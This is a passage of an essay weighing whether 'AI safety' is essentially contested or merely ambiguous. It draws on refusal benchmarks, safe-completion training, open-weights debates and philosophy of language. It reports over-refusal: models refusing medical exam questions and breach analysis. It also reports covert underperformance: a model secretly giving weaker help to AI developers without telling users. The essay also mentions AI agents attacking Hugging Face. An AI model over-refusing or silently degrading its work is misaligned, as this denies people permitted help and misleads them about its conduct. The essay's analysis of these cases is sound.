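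The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. Models that refused more were not always better at separating dual-use requests from benign ones. Grok 4.20 was best at this, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions of Claude, and it did not refuse more of the dual-use requests. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 extra prompts that Weidener and colleagues included because any model should refuse them.

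One weakness of their scoring is that it rewards models for refusing dual-use requests. One such request was for a protein that would bind tightly to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might be the start of an antidote. Developers also disagree about which requests models should refuse. In two sets of prompts from *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals on dangerous biology, only ten prompts were refused by all 52 models, or four by a stricter standard.

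### Answering part of the question

Some over-refusal is a fault in training. Developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to refuse whatever those requests have in common, including harmless phrases. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this mechanism and a training method that accounts for it. The method made models better at resisting attacks while still answering harmless requests.

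*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes a change in what OpenAI trains its models to do. Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. Two prompts in the paper show how easily this went wrong. Both asked for the same details about igniting a material used in fireworks, but the o3 model answered the one in technical language and refused the blunter one. People who wrote the rules for such models had to choose between excessive caution, such as "never answer virology requests", and the risk of giving dangerous help.

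The new method, "safe completion", judges the answer instead of the person asking. During training, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well it keeps to OpenAI's safety policy and one for how helpful it is. The model's reward is the product of the two. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a complete recipe for a weapon scores 0 and 1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.1, 0 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. It still refuses when no part of the answer would be safe, but it gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

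Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5, which had the new training, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. In the smaller pair, the new method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe, and the models were more helpful. However, OpenAI judged the answers against its own policy, so the results will not persuade someone who thinks the policy is wrong. Later work has continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps refusals but makes them more explanatory and constructive.

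A model with this training could tell the student how influenza enters cells and, in general terms, why strains differ, while leaving out laboratory steps. That answer could fit nearly all the uses of the term. The goals still strictly conflict over the details that a vaccine researcher needs and an attacker wants. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the example of predicting how a genetic change affects a virus's outer shell. This helps scientists design gene therapies, but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic planned to give approved researchers a version without the biology limits, which would remove the conflict only for them.

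### Money, attention and "safetywashing"

Competition for attention is harder to measure than refusal. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (October 2026) replied to several suspicions about AI companies that warn of extinction. One was that they want to distract people from nearer harms, since coverage of extinction takes newspaper space from plagiarism or water use. He answered that the warnings are sincere. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad. Leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei had also voiced the fear before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence against a plot, but sincere warnings can still crowd out other news.

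A different problem for research budgets is that companies may be able to count ordinary product development as safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety tests measured anything apart from general ability. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to find the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then checked whether models that ranked higher in capability also ranked higher on each safety test, and counted a correlation below 40% as low.

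Two "alignment" tests, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people prefer. Their scores had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment tests behaved much like additional capability tests. Scores for truthfulness and for understanding everyday ethics also rose with capability. Scores for social bias did not, and more capable models got worse safety scores on a test of weapons-related knowledge, which counts knowing less as safer.

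Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety. They wanted "AI safety" to mean research goals that can be measured separately from general capability. Most people would not consider a chat-preference contest a safety test, so the highest correlations partly reflect how loosely researchers used the word "alignment". An improvement that correlates strongly with capability can still be real. If better models cause fewer accidents, people are safer, even if the improvement required no safety funding.

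Ren and colleagues also point to a strict conflict. More capable systems have fewer random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands, so greater capability can improve safety in the engineering sense while reducing it in the security sense.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that sent some requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters covered cyberattacks, attempts to copy the model's abilities and, for the time being, most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than ideal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little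 too trigger-happy".

The problem could affect students too. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) records refusals of anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions from medical exams, and of routine cases of inherited disease. The study did not establish whether the published filter caused these refusals, but it probably did, given what Anthropic had announced about biology. Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%, but that average includes people who never ask about medicine, so the share could be higher for medical students.

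A different restriction caused the outcry. According to a passage in the system card, which Willison (2026) quoted the day after the launch, Fable would give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, and users would not be told. Anthropic's reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development and that the limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the company's rules. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that experts expected the restriction to hinder Chinese laboratories. The restriction thus served the goals behind both the catastrophe and security uses of "AI safety".

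The critics objected most to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Engineers could object too, since nobody can write a convincing safety case for a system whose performance may drop without warning.

Anthropic gave way the next evening, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Willison reproduced. Fable would now switch openly to Opus 4.8 for these requests, and software developers would get a reason. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests, so secrecy had been a way to reduce over-refusal.

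The change answered the complaint about honesty and kept the restriction, so much of the conflict came from the method rather than the goals. Willison still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, thought it applied to the wrong people. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, he proposed that the leading laboratory stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier would not advance. He and Anthropic were both talking about slowing AI's self-improvement. But under his plan, a rival could use the model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier.

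Two days after the apology, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality, so it switched both off worldwide, as The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* recounts. About 100 cybersecurity leaders protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* added that rival models had similar hacking abilities, and that delaying attackers has some value but "friction is not safety". Anthropic later restored both models. The government and its critics both used "safety" to mean security, but they reached opposite conclusions.

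### Open or closed models

The same disagreement returned in July on a larger scale. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was considering action against such models. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google soon signed it, but Anthropic did not.

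The signatories said openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argued that outsiders can find an open model's flaws and build protections, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They conceded that nobody can recall a model's weights after release, and that altered copies are hard to trace.

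The attack on Hugging Face supports their point about defenders. American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code for the people investigating the breach. The Next Web reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did the analysis instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. The American models' refusals would count as safe on a harmlessness test, but they hindered security work.

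Amodei replied three days after the letter, in a statement for Anthropic. He opposed a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might quickly help somebody use common materials to turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to deliver. He wanted compulsory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment dangers.

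Amodei's point about biology and the Hugging Face example can both be right. Software companies can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to everyone, which favours sharing good tools, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. Whether openness is safer may therefore depend on the kind of attack, and tests could help settle this.

No test could settle some other parts of the dispute. Amodei's main fear was that authoritarian governments would overtake the United States in AI. The law firm Mishcon de Reya answered that this might be correct as American policy, "but it is not a safety argument". It is a safety argument if "safety" is used in the security sense. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, identified a conflict that holds by definition, because no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides about it, and deal with catastrophic risks. That conflict arises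 only if the right to publish is unconditional, whereas the letter had asked politicians to avoid "premature restrictions".

### Petti's charge

Matthew Petti turned these complaints into a general accusation in "The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe", published in the libertarian magazine Reason on 22 September 2026. He writes that AI companies and the people who fear extinction share an almost religious belief that superintelligence will soon replace humanity. He argues that this belief makes both groups want the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". In his view, a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and from having the tools to defend itself. He adds that the same beliefs lead companies to design AI in ways that make it harder to control.

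Howard made part of this argument earlier, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), where he warned that safety rules would leave only established companies with access to the full models. He thought nobody could guarantee that a general-purpose model was harmless, just as nobody could build a computer that can't be used for blackmail. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, likewise considers concentrated power the greatest risk.

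Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't answer Petti, who already thinks these people believe what they say. Alexander replies more directly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He writes that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral about open weights, and he knows of none that makes opposing them central to its work. He is neutral himself. Closed models are about six months ahead, which he thinks would leave time to prepare for a dangerous open one, and he expects governments to act after the first small disaster. He accepts that AI might improve too fast for that. His admission that some groups have proposed rules that would effectively ban open models, though that was not their aim, gives Petti's charge some support.

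Amodei's reply about biology is more fundamental because it challenges Petti's assumption that spreading the technology lets people protect themselves. Petti's argument is more convincing for software, where many people can find and repair flaws, than for a virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Preventing catastrophe also does not have to mean secrecy, since testing before release could give the public more information about closed models.

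## Is "AI safety" an essentially contested concept or just an ambiguous phrase?

Petti's title puts "AI Safety" in quotation marks, but not "Less Safe". He distrusts the movement but still treats "safe" as praise. He and the people he criticises may therefore be competing over what deserves that praise, as people do with "fair" or "democratic". Or they may be using one phrase for several subjects.

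These two diagnoses call for different responses. Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right response seems to be to declare it over. People who mean different things by a word can explain what they mean and stop arguing. Such explanations won't settle a disagreement about what deserves praise, and anyone who fixes a definition for the people involved takes a side.

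### Gallie's champions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) noticed that people who disagree about art or democracy keep arguing even after they learn that they use the word differently. Each side insists that its own use is the proper one and offers arguments and evidence for it. Gallie wanted to show that such a dispute can be rational even if no argument will ever end it.

He imagined a sport something like skittles, in which teams bowl at targets. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. Nobody keeps score, there are no judges, and play never stops. "The champions" are the team that plays the game best. Each team has loyal supporters, and a good performance or a persuasive comment can win over people who are undecided. Everyone may admit that the team with the largest and loudest following at any moment is the "effective" champion.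 The other teams' supporters still call their own teams the true champions, because they sincerely believe those teams play better. The teams are competing both for the title and over what a champion should be good at.

Gallie's theory has seven conditions:

1. The concept is "appraisive", so people who apply it are crediting something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
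3. People can describe the achievement in rival ways by ranking its parts differently.
4. The achievement is "open", meaning that it can change greatly with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some understanding of their standards.
6. All sides derive their use from an original exemplar, or model, whose authority they accept.
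7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to preserve or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie added the exemplar and the benefits of competition to answer the objection that the teams may only think they are playing the same game. One may be practising fast bowling and another straight bowling, with their shared use of the word "champions" hiding the difference. He replied that they are playing the same game if each developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of one earlier team, or of a tradition of teams. They all accept that earlier play as the way to play, but emphasise different parts of it.

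Gallie admitted that his real examples fit these conditions imperfectly. "A Christian life" came closest. Art has several independent traditions, so he could not directly apply the requirement of a single exemplar. For democracy, he pointed to a long history of revolts and reforms against inequality, and noted that many different movements claim to draw on the French Revolution. "AI safety" therefore doesn't have to meet every condition exactly.

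### Is safety something people value?

Calling an AI system safe is normally praise. But "AI safety" also names a field and a movement, so calling someone an AI safety researcher need not be praise. The Foundation for Freedom Online and Dossier use the phrase as an accusation, but they object to what they think the movement does in the name of safety, much as a voter may despise a party with "Democratic" in its name and still value democracy.

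The first condition requires people to value the achievement, but not above everything else, so it can hold even if some people care more about speed or freedom than about safety. A better objection is that safety may not be an achievement, since it consists of things not happening. A company whose chatbot has never hurt anybody may just have been lucky. Engineers can answer that a safety case must explain why harm is unlikely, so a lucky record is not enough. The condition therefore holds for "safe AI", but not for "AI safety" as the name of a movement.

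The concept of safe AI is also complex, because people judge safety by who bears a risk and who benefits, as well as by the size of the risk. It is open because what safety requires keeps changing with the technology. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues worried about a cleaning robot that might break a vase, and ten years later AI agents spent a week attacking Hugging Face.

It is less certain that people are ranking the parts of one achievement differently. Gallie stresses that even the fastest bowling team must pay some attention to direction. Some disputes about AI are like this. Two engineers may both want a diagnostic program to miss few tumours and reach many patients, but weigh these aims differently. However, a researcher trying to control a superintelligent machine can ignore biased hiring software completely, and a company can correct its hiring software without thinking about extinction.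 The researcher and the company seem to be pursuing separate achievements.

The fifth condition holds for the people who argue about "AI safety", but not for everyone who uses the term. They usually know that others dispute their use of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, defend their broad conception against narrower ones. But a company that publishes its chatbot's refusal rates under the heading "safety" may not have considered any other use.

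### The missing exemplar

Gallie's requirement of a shared exemplar is the hardest to meet. One candidate is Yampolskiy's coining of the term in 2010, but somebody who studies discrimination has no reason to defer to his work on superintelligence. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, goes back further, to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people, but only the use of the term for catastrophic risks descends from that essay. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appealed to people with different worries, but Amodei and colleagues treated fairness and security as separate subjects.

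Safety engineering has a stronger claim to be the exemplar. Airlines and aircraft makers have made flying very safe, and almost everyone admires them for it. Yampolskiy's original phrase ended in "safety engineering", and Wang finds that conventional safety science influenced the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination. Gallie accepted a tradition as an exemplar, so an engineer, a campaigner against biased software and a researcher who fears extinction could all claim to be continuing the work of the people who made flying safe.

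They would not all be equally convincing. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, whereas Yampolskiy and Spellchecker feared there would be no second chance with a superintelligence. Someone who wants to keep aviation's lessons without the trial and error is changing the exemplar a great deal. People who consider "AI safety" a form of censorship would not accept aviation as a model for handling speech, and security specialists are more likely to look to computer security or defence.

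The six uses taken together lack an exemplar. They may share a wish to prevent harm from AI, which is roughly how Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field, but a wish is not an achievement that anybody can imitate. "Preventing harm" is closer to "the cause of right", which Gallie thought hopelessly vague, than to democracy, which he thought vague but usable. Safety engineering may supply an exemplar for a smaller group of the uses.

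It is also doubtful whether competition between the uses improves anything, though there is some evidence that it can. Complaints about over-refusal encouraged developers to find ways of giving useful answers without the dangerous details, and the outcry over Claude Fable 5 made Anthropic disclose a hidden restriction. But Gallie warned that competition could do too much harm, for instance if it split the teams' supporters into savage political camps. In American politics, "AI safety" has already become part of arguments over "wokeness". Gallie left the same question open for democracy, so this condition cannot settle whether "AI safety" is essentially contested.

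### Criticisms of Gallie

Writing about the rule of law in 2002, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took "essentially contested" to mean that people disagree about the core of a concept, and not just about borderline cases. He found that legal scholars often used the term for any concept that people argued about fiercely. Disagreement about who is bald is only about borderline cases, such as a man with thinning hair, because everyone agrees that a man with no hair is bald. People disagree about the core of "AI safety", since some researchers see extinction as the central case and others see it as a distraction.

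Waldron also proposed replacing the exemplar with a shared problem. He thought people who argue about the rule of law are offering rival solutions to the problem of how to make the law govern instead of powerful individuals. A shared problem suits AI better than an exemplar does, because nobody has yet built a safe superintelligence for others to copy. The problem might be how to enjoy the benefits of AI without unacceptable harm.

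That description makes the problem sound more unified than it is. Rival solutions to one problem compete because people need only one that works, but controlling a superintelligent machine and removing bias from lending software are separate problems, and people need solutions to both. If researchers learned how to keep such a machine under control, banks would still have to deal with biased lending software, and removing that bias would make the machine no easier to control.

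Another criticism is that the theory leads to relativism. If no general principle can show which use is best, one use may seem as good as another. Gallie replied that an argument can have logical force even for people it fails to convert. In his example, a team's brilliant play may give a wavering supporter of a similar team good reason to change sides, while supporters of other teams stay loyal but admit they have seen something important. The attack on Hugging Face could have a similar effect. An engineer who already had some fear of losing control of AI might reasonably begin to put that danger first. A campaigner against biased lending need not do the same, but should accept that the attack is relevant evidence.

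This answer depends on the two people sharing some concerns. It works for the engineer, who already wanted to prevent machines from behaving unexpectedly, but it would not work for someone who used "AI safety" only to mean controlling hate speech, because the attack has nothing to do with hate speech.

The political scientists David Collier, Fernando Daniel Hidalgo and Andra Olivia Maciuceanu (2006) treated Gallie's conditions as a framework for studying disputes rather than a strict definition. On their reading, "AI safety" is clearly a contested concept, since it is valued, complex and open, and people argue over it. But some merely confused terms would also qualify. Gallie included the exemplar condition to exclude such terms, so a reader who relaxes it needs another way to detect confusion.

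Scholars also disagree about why such concepts are contested. *Tulkintoja olennaisesti kiistellyistä käsitteistä* ("Interpretations of essentially contested concepts") distinguishes four approaches, which focus on the properties of concepts, social processes, historical change or the nature of politics. The social approach explains a good deal of the dispute over "AI safety". Grants, official posts and legal powers come with the label, so people would have reason to fight over it even if its meaning were clear.

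### What is left when nobody may say "safety"

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers another way to detect confusion. It begins with William James's story of a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel keeps to the opposite side of the trunk. People agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, but disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James pointed out that the man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but never passes from its front to its side to its back. Once people separate these two meanings of "going round", they have nothing left to dispute.

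In Chalmers's test, the two sides stop using the suspect word and look for a disagreement that was part of the original dispute and that they can state without the word. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than language. If they don't, it was verbal. A disagreement counts as part of the original dispute only if settling it either way would also settle the original.

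When people disagree about a definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two numbered terms. "Safety-1" might mean freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and "safety-2" the prevention of human extinction. The two sides can then ask whether they disagree about what either one requires. He thinks it usually matters little which of the two is "really" safety.

Suppose a bank's software rejects black applicants more often than white applicants with the same income and debts. One researcher says, "That's an AI safety problem." Another says, "No, AI safety is about extinction." If they stop using the word "safety", they may find that they both think the software discriminates, that the bank should correct it and that a future AI might kill everyone. In that case, they disagreed only about what "AI safety" means.

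Two other researchers might have a real disagreement, with one thinking the chance of extinction is negligible and the other putting it at one in ten. But even if they came to agree on one in ten, they could still argue about whether biased lending belongs to "AI safety". By Chalmers's standard, the disagreements about extinction and lending were separate all along, though the shared term made them look like one.

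The researchers may also disagree about whether the next grant should go to work on lending or on superintelligence. Settling that disagreement might well settle what they call "AI safety", but only because the grantmaker funds work under that name. Chalmers sets aside connections that depend on the word in this way, so he would still class the dispute over "AI safety" as verbal. But he does not think all verbal disputes are pointless. Whether people call an act "torture" or "terrorism" can change how they treat it, and the meaning of "murder" matters in court.

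Sometimes people need to ban more than one word. A company that filters hate speech and a critic who calls this censorship might replace "unsafe" with "harmful", and then argue about which answers are harmful. If they gave up both words, they would still disagree about whether a chatbot should write an ethnic joke for an adult who asks for one. No choice of words will remove that disagreement, because it is about freedom and offence.

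### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which contains the sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, described the company's culture as "safety-first" hours before the shares went on sale. The two descriptions appear to contradict each other, but the two sides could be using "safe" differently.

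Most of the statement can be made without the words "safe" or "safety". The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, after the company warned that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. The Center for AI Safety's specific charges include Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development even if its rivals continued (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

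Anthropic's reply can also be stated without the word. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that it can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to make other companies compete on care as well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to kill everyone. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a careful leading company makes its rivals more careful or makes the race faster. This dispute is not merely verbal, because evidence could bear on it and resolving it would do much to settle whether Anthropic deserves to be called safe.

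The agreement among the signatories is more doubtful. Chalmers observes that agreement can be merely verbal too, when people accept the same sentence because they understand it differently. *The MisAnthropic Statement* was signed by Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed such fears. Other signatories include Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on bias in algorithms, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Yampolskiy, who says he coined "AI safety", also signed it.

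These people probably don't have the same idea of a safe AI company. Soares would want Anthropic to stop trying to build superintelligence, while Verdon presumably would not. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its conduct, but even the complaint about "self-serving regulation" can be read in two ways. Somebody who dislikes regulation may take it to mean that Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors. Somebody who wants more regulation may connect it to the center's claim, reported by Constantin, that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. People who object to too much regulation and people who object to too little can therefore sign the same statement.

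Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, acknowledged that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", but said they all recognise the danger of a company that believes its own dominance is for the greater good. They can state that shared concern without the word "safe", so their agreement is only partly a matter of wording.

Other people call Anthropic unsafe for a reason not given in the statement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said Anthropic had always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her remarks appear in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Adler and Khlaaf could both call Anthropic unsafe, but a change that satisfied one might not satisfy the other. For example, stopping work on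 self-improving AI would not fix the errors Anthropic's chatbot already makes.

### Arguing about a word by using it

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why people often keep arguing after they learn that they mean different things by a word. They discuss an example from the philosopher R. M. Hare, while rejecting its stereotype of native peoples. A missionary meets cannibals who also use "good" as their general word of praise. The cannibals call people good for collecting scalps, while the missionary calls people good for being meek and gentle. Hare reasoned that since the missionary and the cannibals plainly disagree, they must mean the same thing by "good".

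Plunkett and Sundell reply that this doesn't follow. Two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how everyone ought to use it. They can do this without saying that they are discussing a word, because each uses it in the way they favour and so puts pressure on the other to do the same. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation.

The two researchers arguing about the bank may be negotiating in this way. "That's an AI safety problem" can be both a description of the software and a demand that people who fund, teach or regulate AI safety pay attention to lending. The reply that safety is about extinction is then a refusal. The dispute can continue after both researchers have explained their definitions because they want different things from the people who use the label.

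US Vice President Kamala Harris did something similar with the word "existential" in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes her to be asking whose safety counts. Harris was claiming for this woman some of the urgency that the summit attached to the word. She knew that the photographs could not cause human extinction, so citing a dictionary definition would not have answered her.

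Adler argued more openly over a label when he told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A company that people regard as the voice of AI safety can influence politicians and attract employees, so he had a practical reason to deny Anthropic that role.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. Two engineers, for example, may mean exactly the same thing by "safe" and still disagree about whether ten extra deaths a year are acceptable. And two editors may negotiate over whether to hyphenate a term without disagreeing about values. Marques concludes that an account of value disputes needs a fuller theory of values than Plunkett and Sundell's idea provides. Finding a negotiation over "AI safety" therefore does not show that its subject is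 important. One also has to find out what the two sides want from the term and whether they have good reasons.

### A word that lets people work together

A loose term can also help people cooperate. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer introduced the idea of a boundary object in a 1989 study of a California zoology museum. Amateur collectors and professional biologists used maps with the same outline of the state, but the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites while the biologists' showed ecological zones. The shared outline let the two groups work together without agreeing about what a map was for.

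Wang thinks "AI safety" is a boundary object. He compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed after Wang wrote about it. The Blueprint dealt with unintended harm in ordinary use, including discrimination. The bill dealt mainly with AI that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could meet the standards of either document and still cause the kind of harm the other addresses.

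Wang points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used "safety" for matters ranging from civil rights and job disruption to biological weapons and the training of models by foreigners. A less welcome example he gives is American limits on chip exports to China, which began mainly as a way to compete but also came to count as AI safety because they restrict who can build powerful models. Wang warns that calling the limits AI safety hides the serious question of whether hostility between the two countries might increase the risk of catastrophe instead of reducing it.

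Gallie's account requires people to be competing to carry on the same achievement, while Wang's requires only that they find a shared boundary object useful. Wang can therefore explain how the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* acted together, which is hard to explain if they are rivals. He has less evidence that the word itself made cooperation possible. The executive order shows that officials put several concerns under one heading, but Wang does not show that people working on civil rights and on biological weapons planned anything together because of it, or that they would not have done so under the heading "AI risks".

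He also argues that recognising "AI safety" as a boundary object allows more people to contest it. This may be true, but the term helps people cooperate while they leave its meaning open. Once they begin to ask whose safety counts, as Wang wants, some may stop cooperating.

### A verdict for each pair of uses

No single diagnosis fits all six uses of "AI safety". Chalmers argues that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so even a judgment about two uses describes only how disputes usually go between people who use the term in those ways.

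The engineering and social-harm uses come closest to being essentially contested in Gallie's sense. Both sides can take safety engineering as their model, and both have to decide which risks are acceptable. Fearnley and Habli's narrow tradition limits the list of harms to health, property and the environment, while Habli himself would add discrimination. Each side can see merit in the other's reasons, since a short list is easier to enforce and a longer one includes harms that matter to the people who suffer them.

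"AI safety" is mainly ambiguous when some people use it for preventing social harm and others for preventing catastrophe. The two groups keep arguing over the name because it attracts money and attention. Critics of censorship who oppose filters on hate speech are in a more serious dispute, but it is about free expression and would continue if everyone stopped saying "safety".

In the table, "contested" means that people hold rival conceptions of the same thing, and "ambiguous" means that they use one name for different things.

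| Pair of uses | What people may still disagree about without the word "safety" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and social-harm | Whether discrimination can make a system's risk unacceptable | Contested |
| Engineering and catastrophe | How to judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened | Contested, if both accept safety engineering as a model |
| Engineering and harmlessness | Whether tests of a chatbot's answers predict injuries in a particular job | A dispute about evidence |
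| Engineering and security | Very little, since both want to prevent accidents and attacks | Ambiguous |
| Engineering and anti-censorship | Very little, since preventing a car crash restricts nobody's speech | Ambiguous |
| Harmlessness and social-harm | Whether to judge single answers or their effect on a whole group | Contested where the harm is discrimination, otherwise ambiguous |
| Harmlessness and catastrophe | How much effort to spend on offensive answers | Ambiguous, with competition for resources |
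| Harmlessness and security | Whether to help a defender when an attacker could ask the same question | A dispute about consequences |
| Harmlessness and anti-censorship | What adults should be free to ask a chatbot | A dispute about freedom |
| Social-harm and catastrophe | Which work deserves money and attention | Ambiguous, with a negotiation over the label |
| Social-harm and security | How much power over AI the state should have | A political dispute |
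| Social-harm and anti-censorship | Whether anyone should limit misinformation and hateful speech | A dispute about freedom |
| Catastrophe and security | Whether hostile people or uncontrolled machines are more dangerous | Ambiguous, with a dispute about facts |
| Catastrophe and anti-censorship | Whether people who warn of extinction want to control speech or, in Musk's version, whether forced lying makes AI dangerous | A dispute about motives or, with Musk, about facts |
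| Security and anti-censorship | Which information is too dangerous to share | A dispute about freedom and risk |

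## Can a word's meaning be changed on purpose?

Some disputes over "AI safety" would be easier to settle if people agreed to use the phrase differently. They could reserve it for the risk of extinction and use another term for problems such as biased lending. Philosophers call proposing changes like this conceptual engineering, and they disagree about whether anyone can make such a change and who should have the power to try.

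Herman Cappelen makes a general case for trying to change words' meanings in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), which he edited with Burgess and Plunkett. He argues that a word could have had any of many slightly different meanings, so it would be surprising if it had ended up with the best one. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that people inherit their concepts from their most foolish ancestors as well as their most intelligent. J. L. Austin had more respect for ordinary language. He thought a distinction that has worked for generations probably marks something real, though he also thought people could improve on ordinary language.

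### What makes one concept better than another

The philosopher of science Rudolf Carnap called his method of improving concepts "explication". According to The Philosopher, he wanted to make concepts such as probability and temperature more precise and more useful for stating scientific laws. In 1950 he set out four criteria for a good replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to take its place in most cases, and it should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can state many general laws with it, and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

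The criteria can conflict. "Fish" once covered whales. Zoologists left whales out, which made their concept less similar to the everyday one. They accepted this because the remaining animals share much more than living in water, so zoologists can say more about all of them.

Zoologists broadly agree on what they want from a classification of animals. Sally Haslanger works on race and gender, where people agree much less about what the concepts are for. In a 2000 article, she asked what practical or intellectual task such concepts should help people do. In *What Are We Talking About?* (2005), she asks what the point of having a concept is and which concept would serve that purpose best. She separates this from asking what people have in mind when they use a word, or what things in the world the word picks out.

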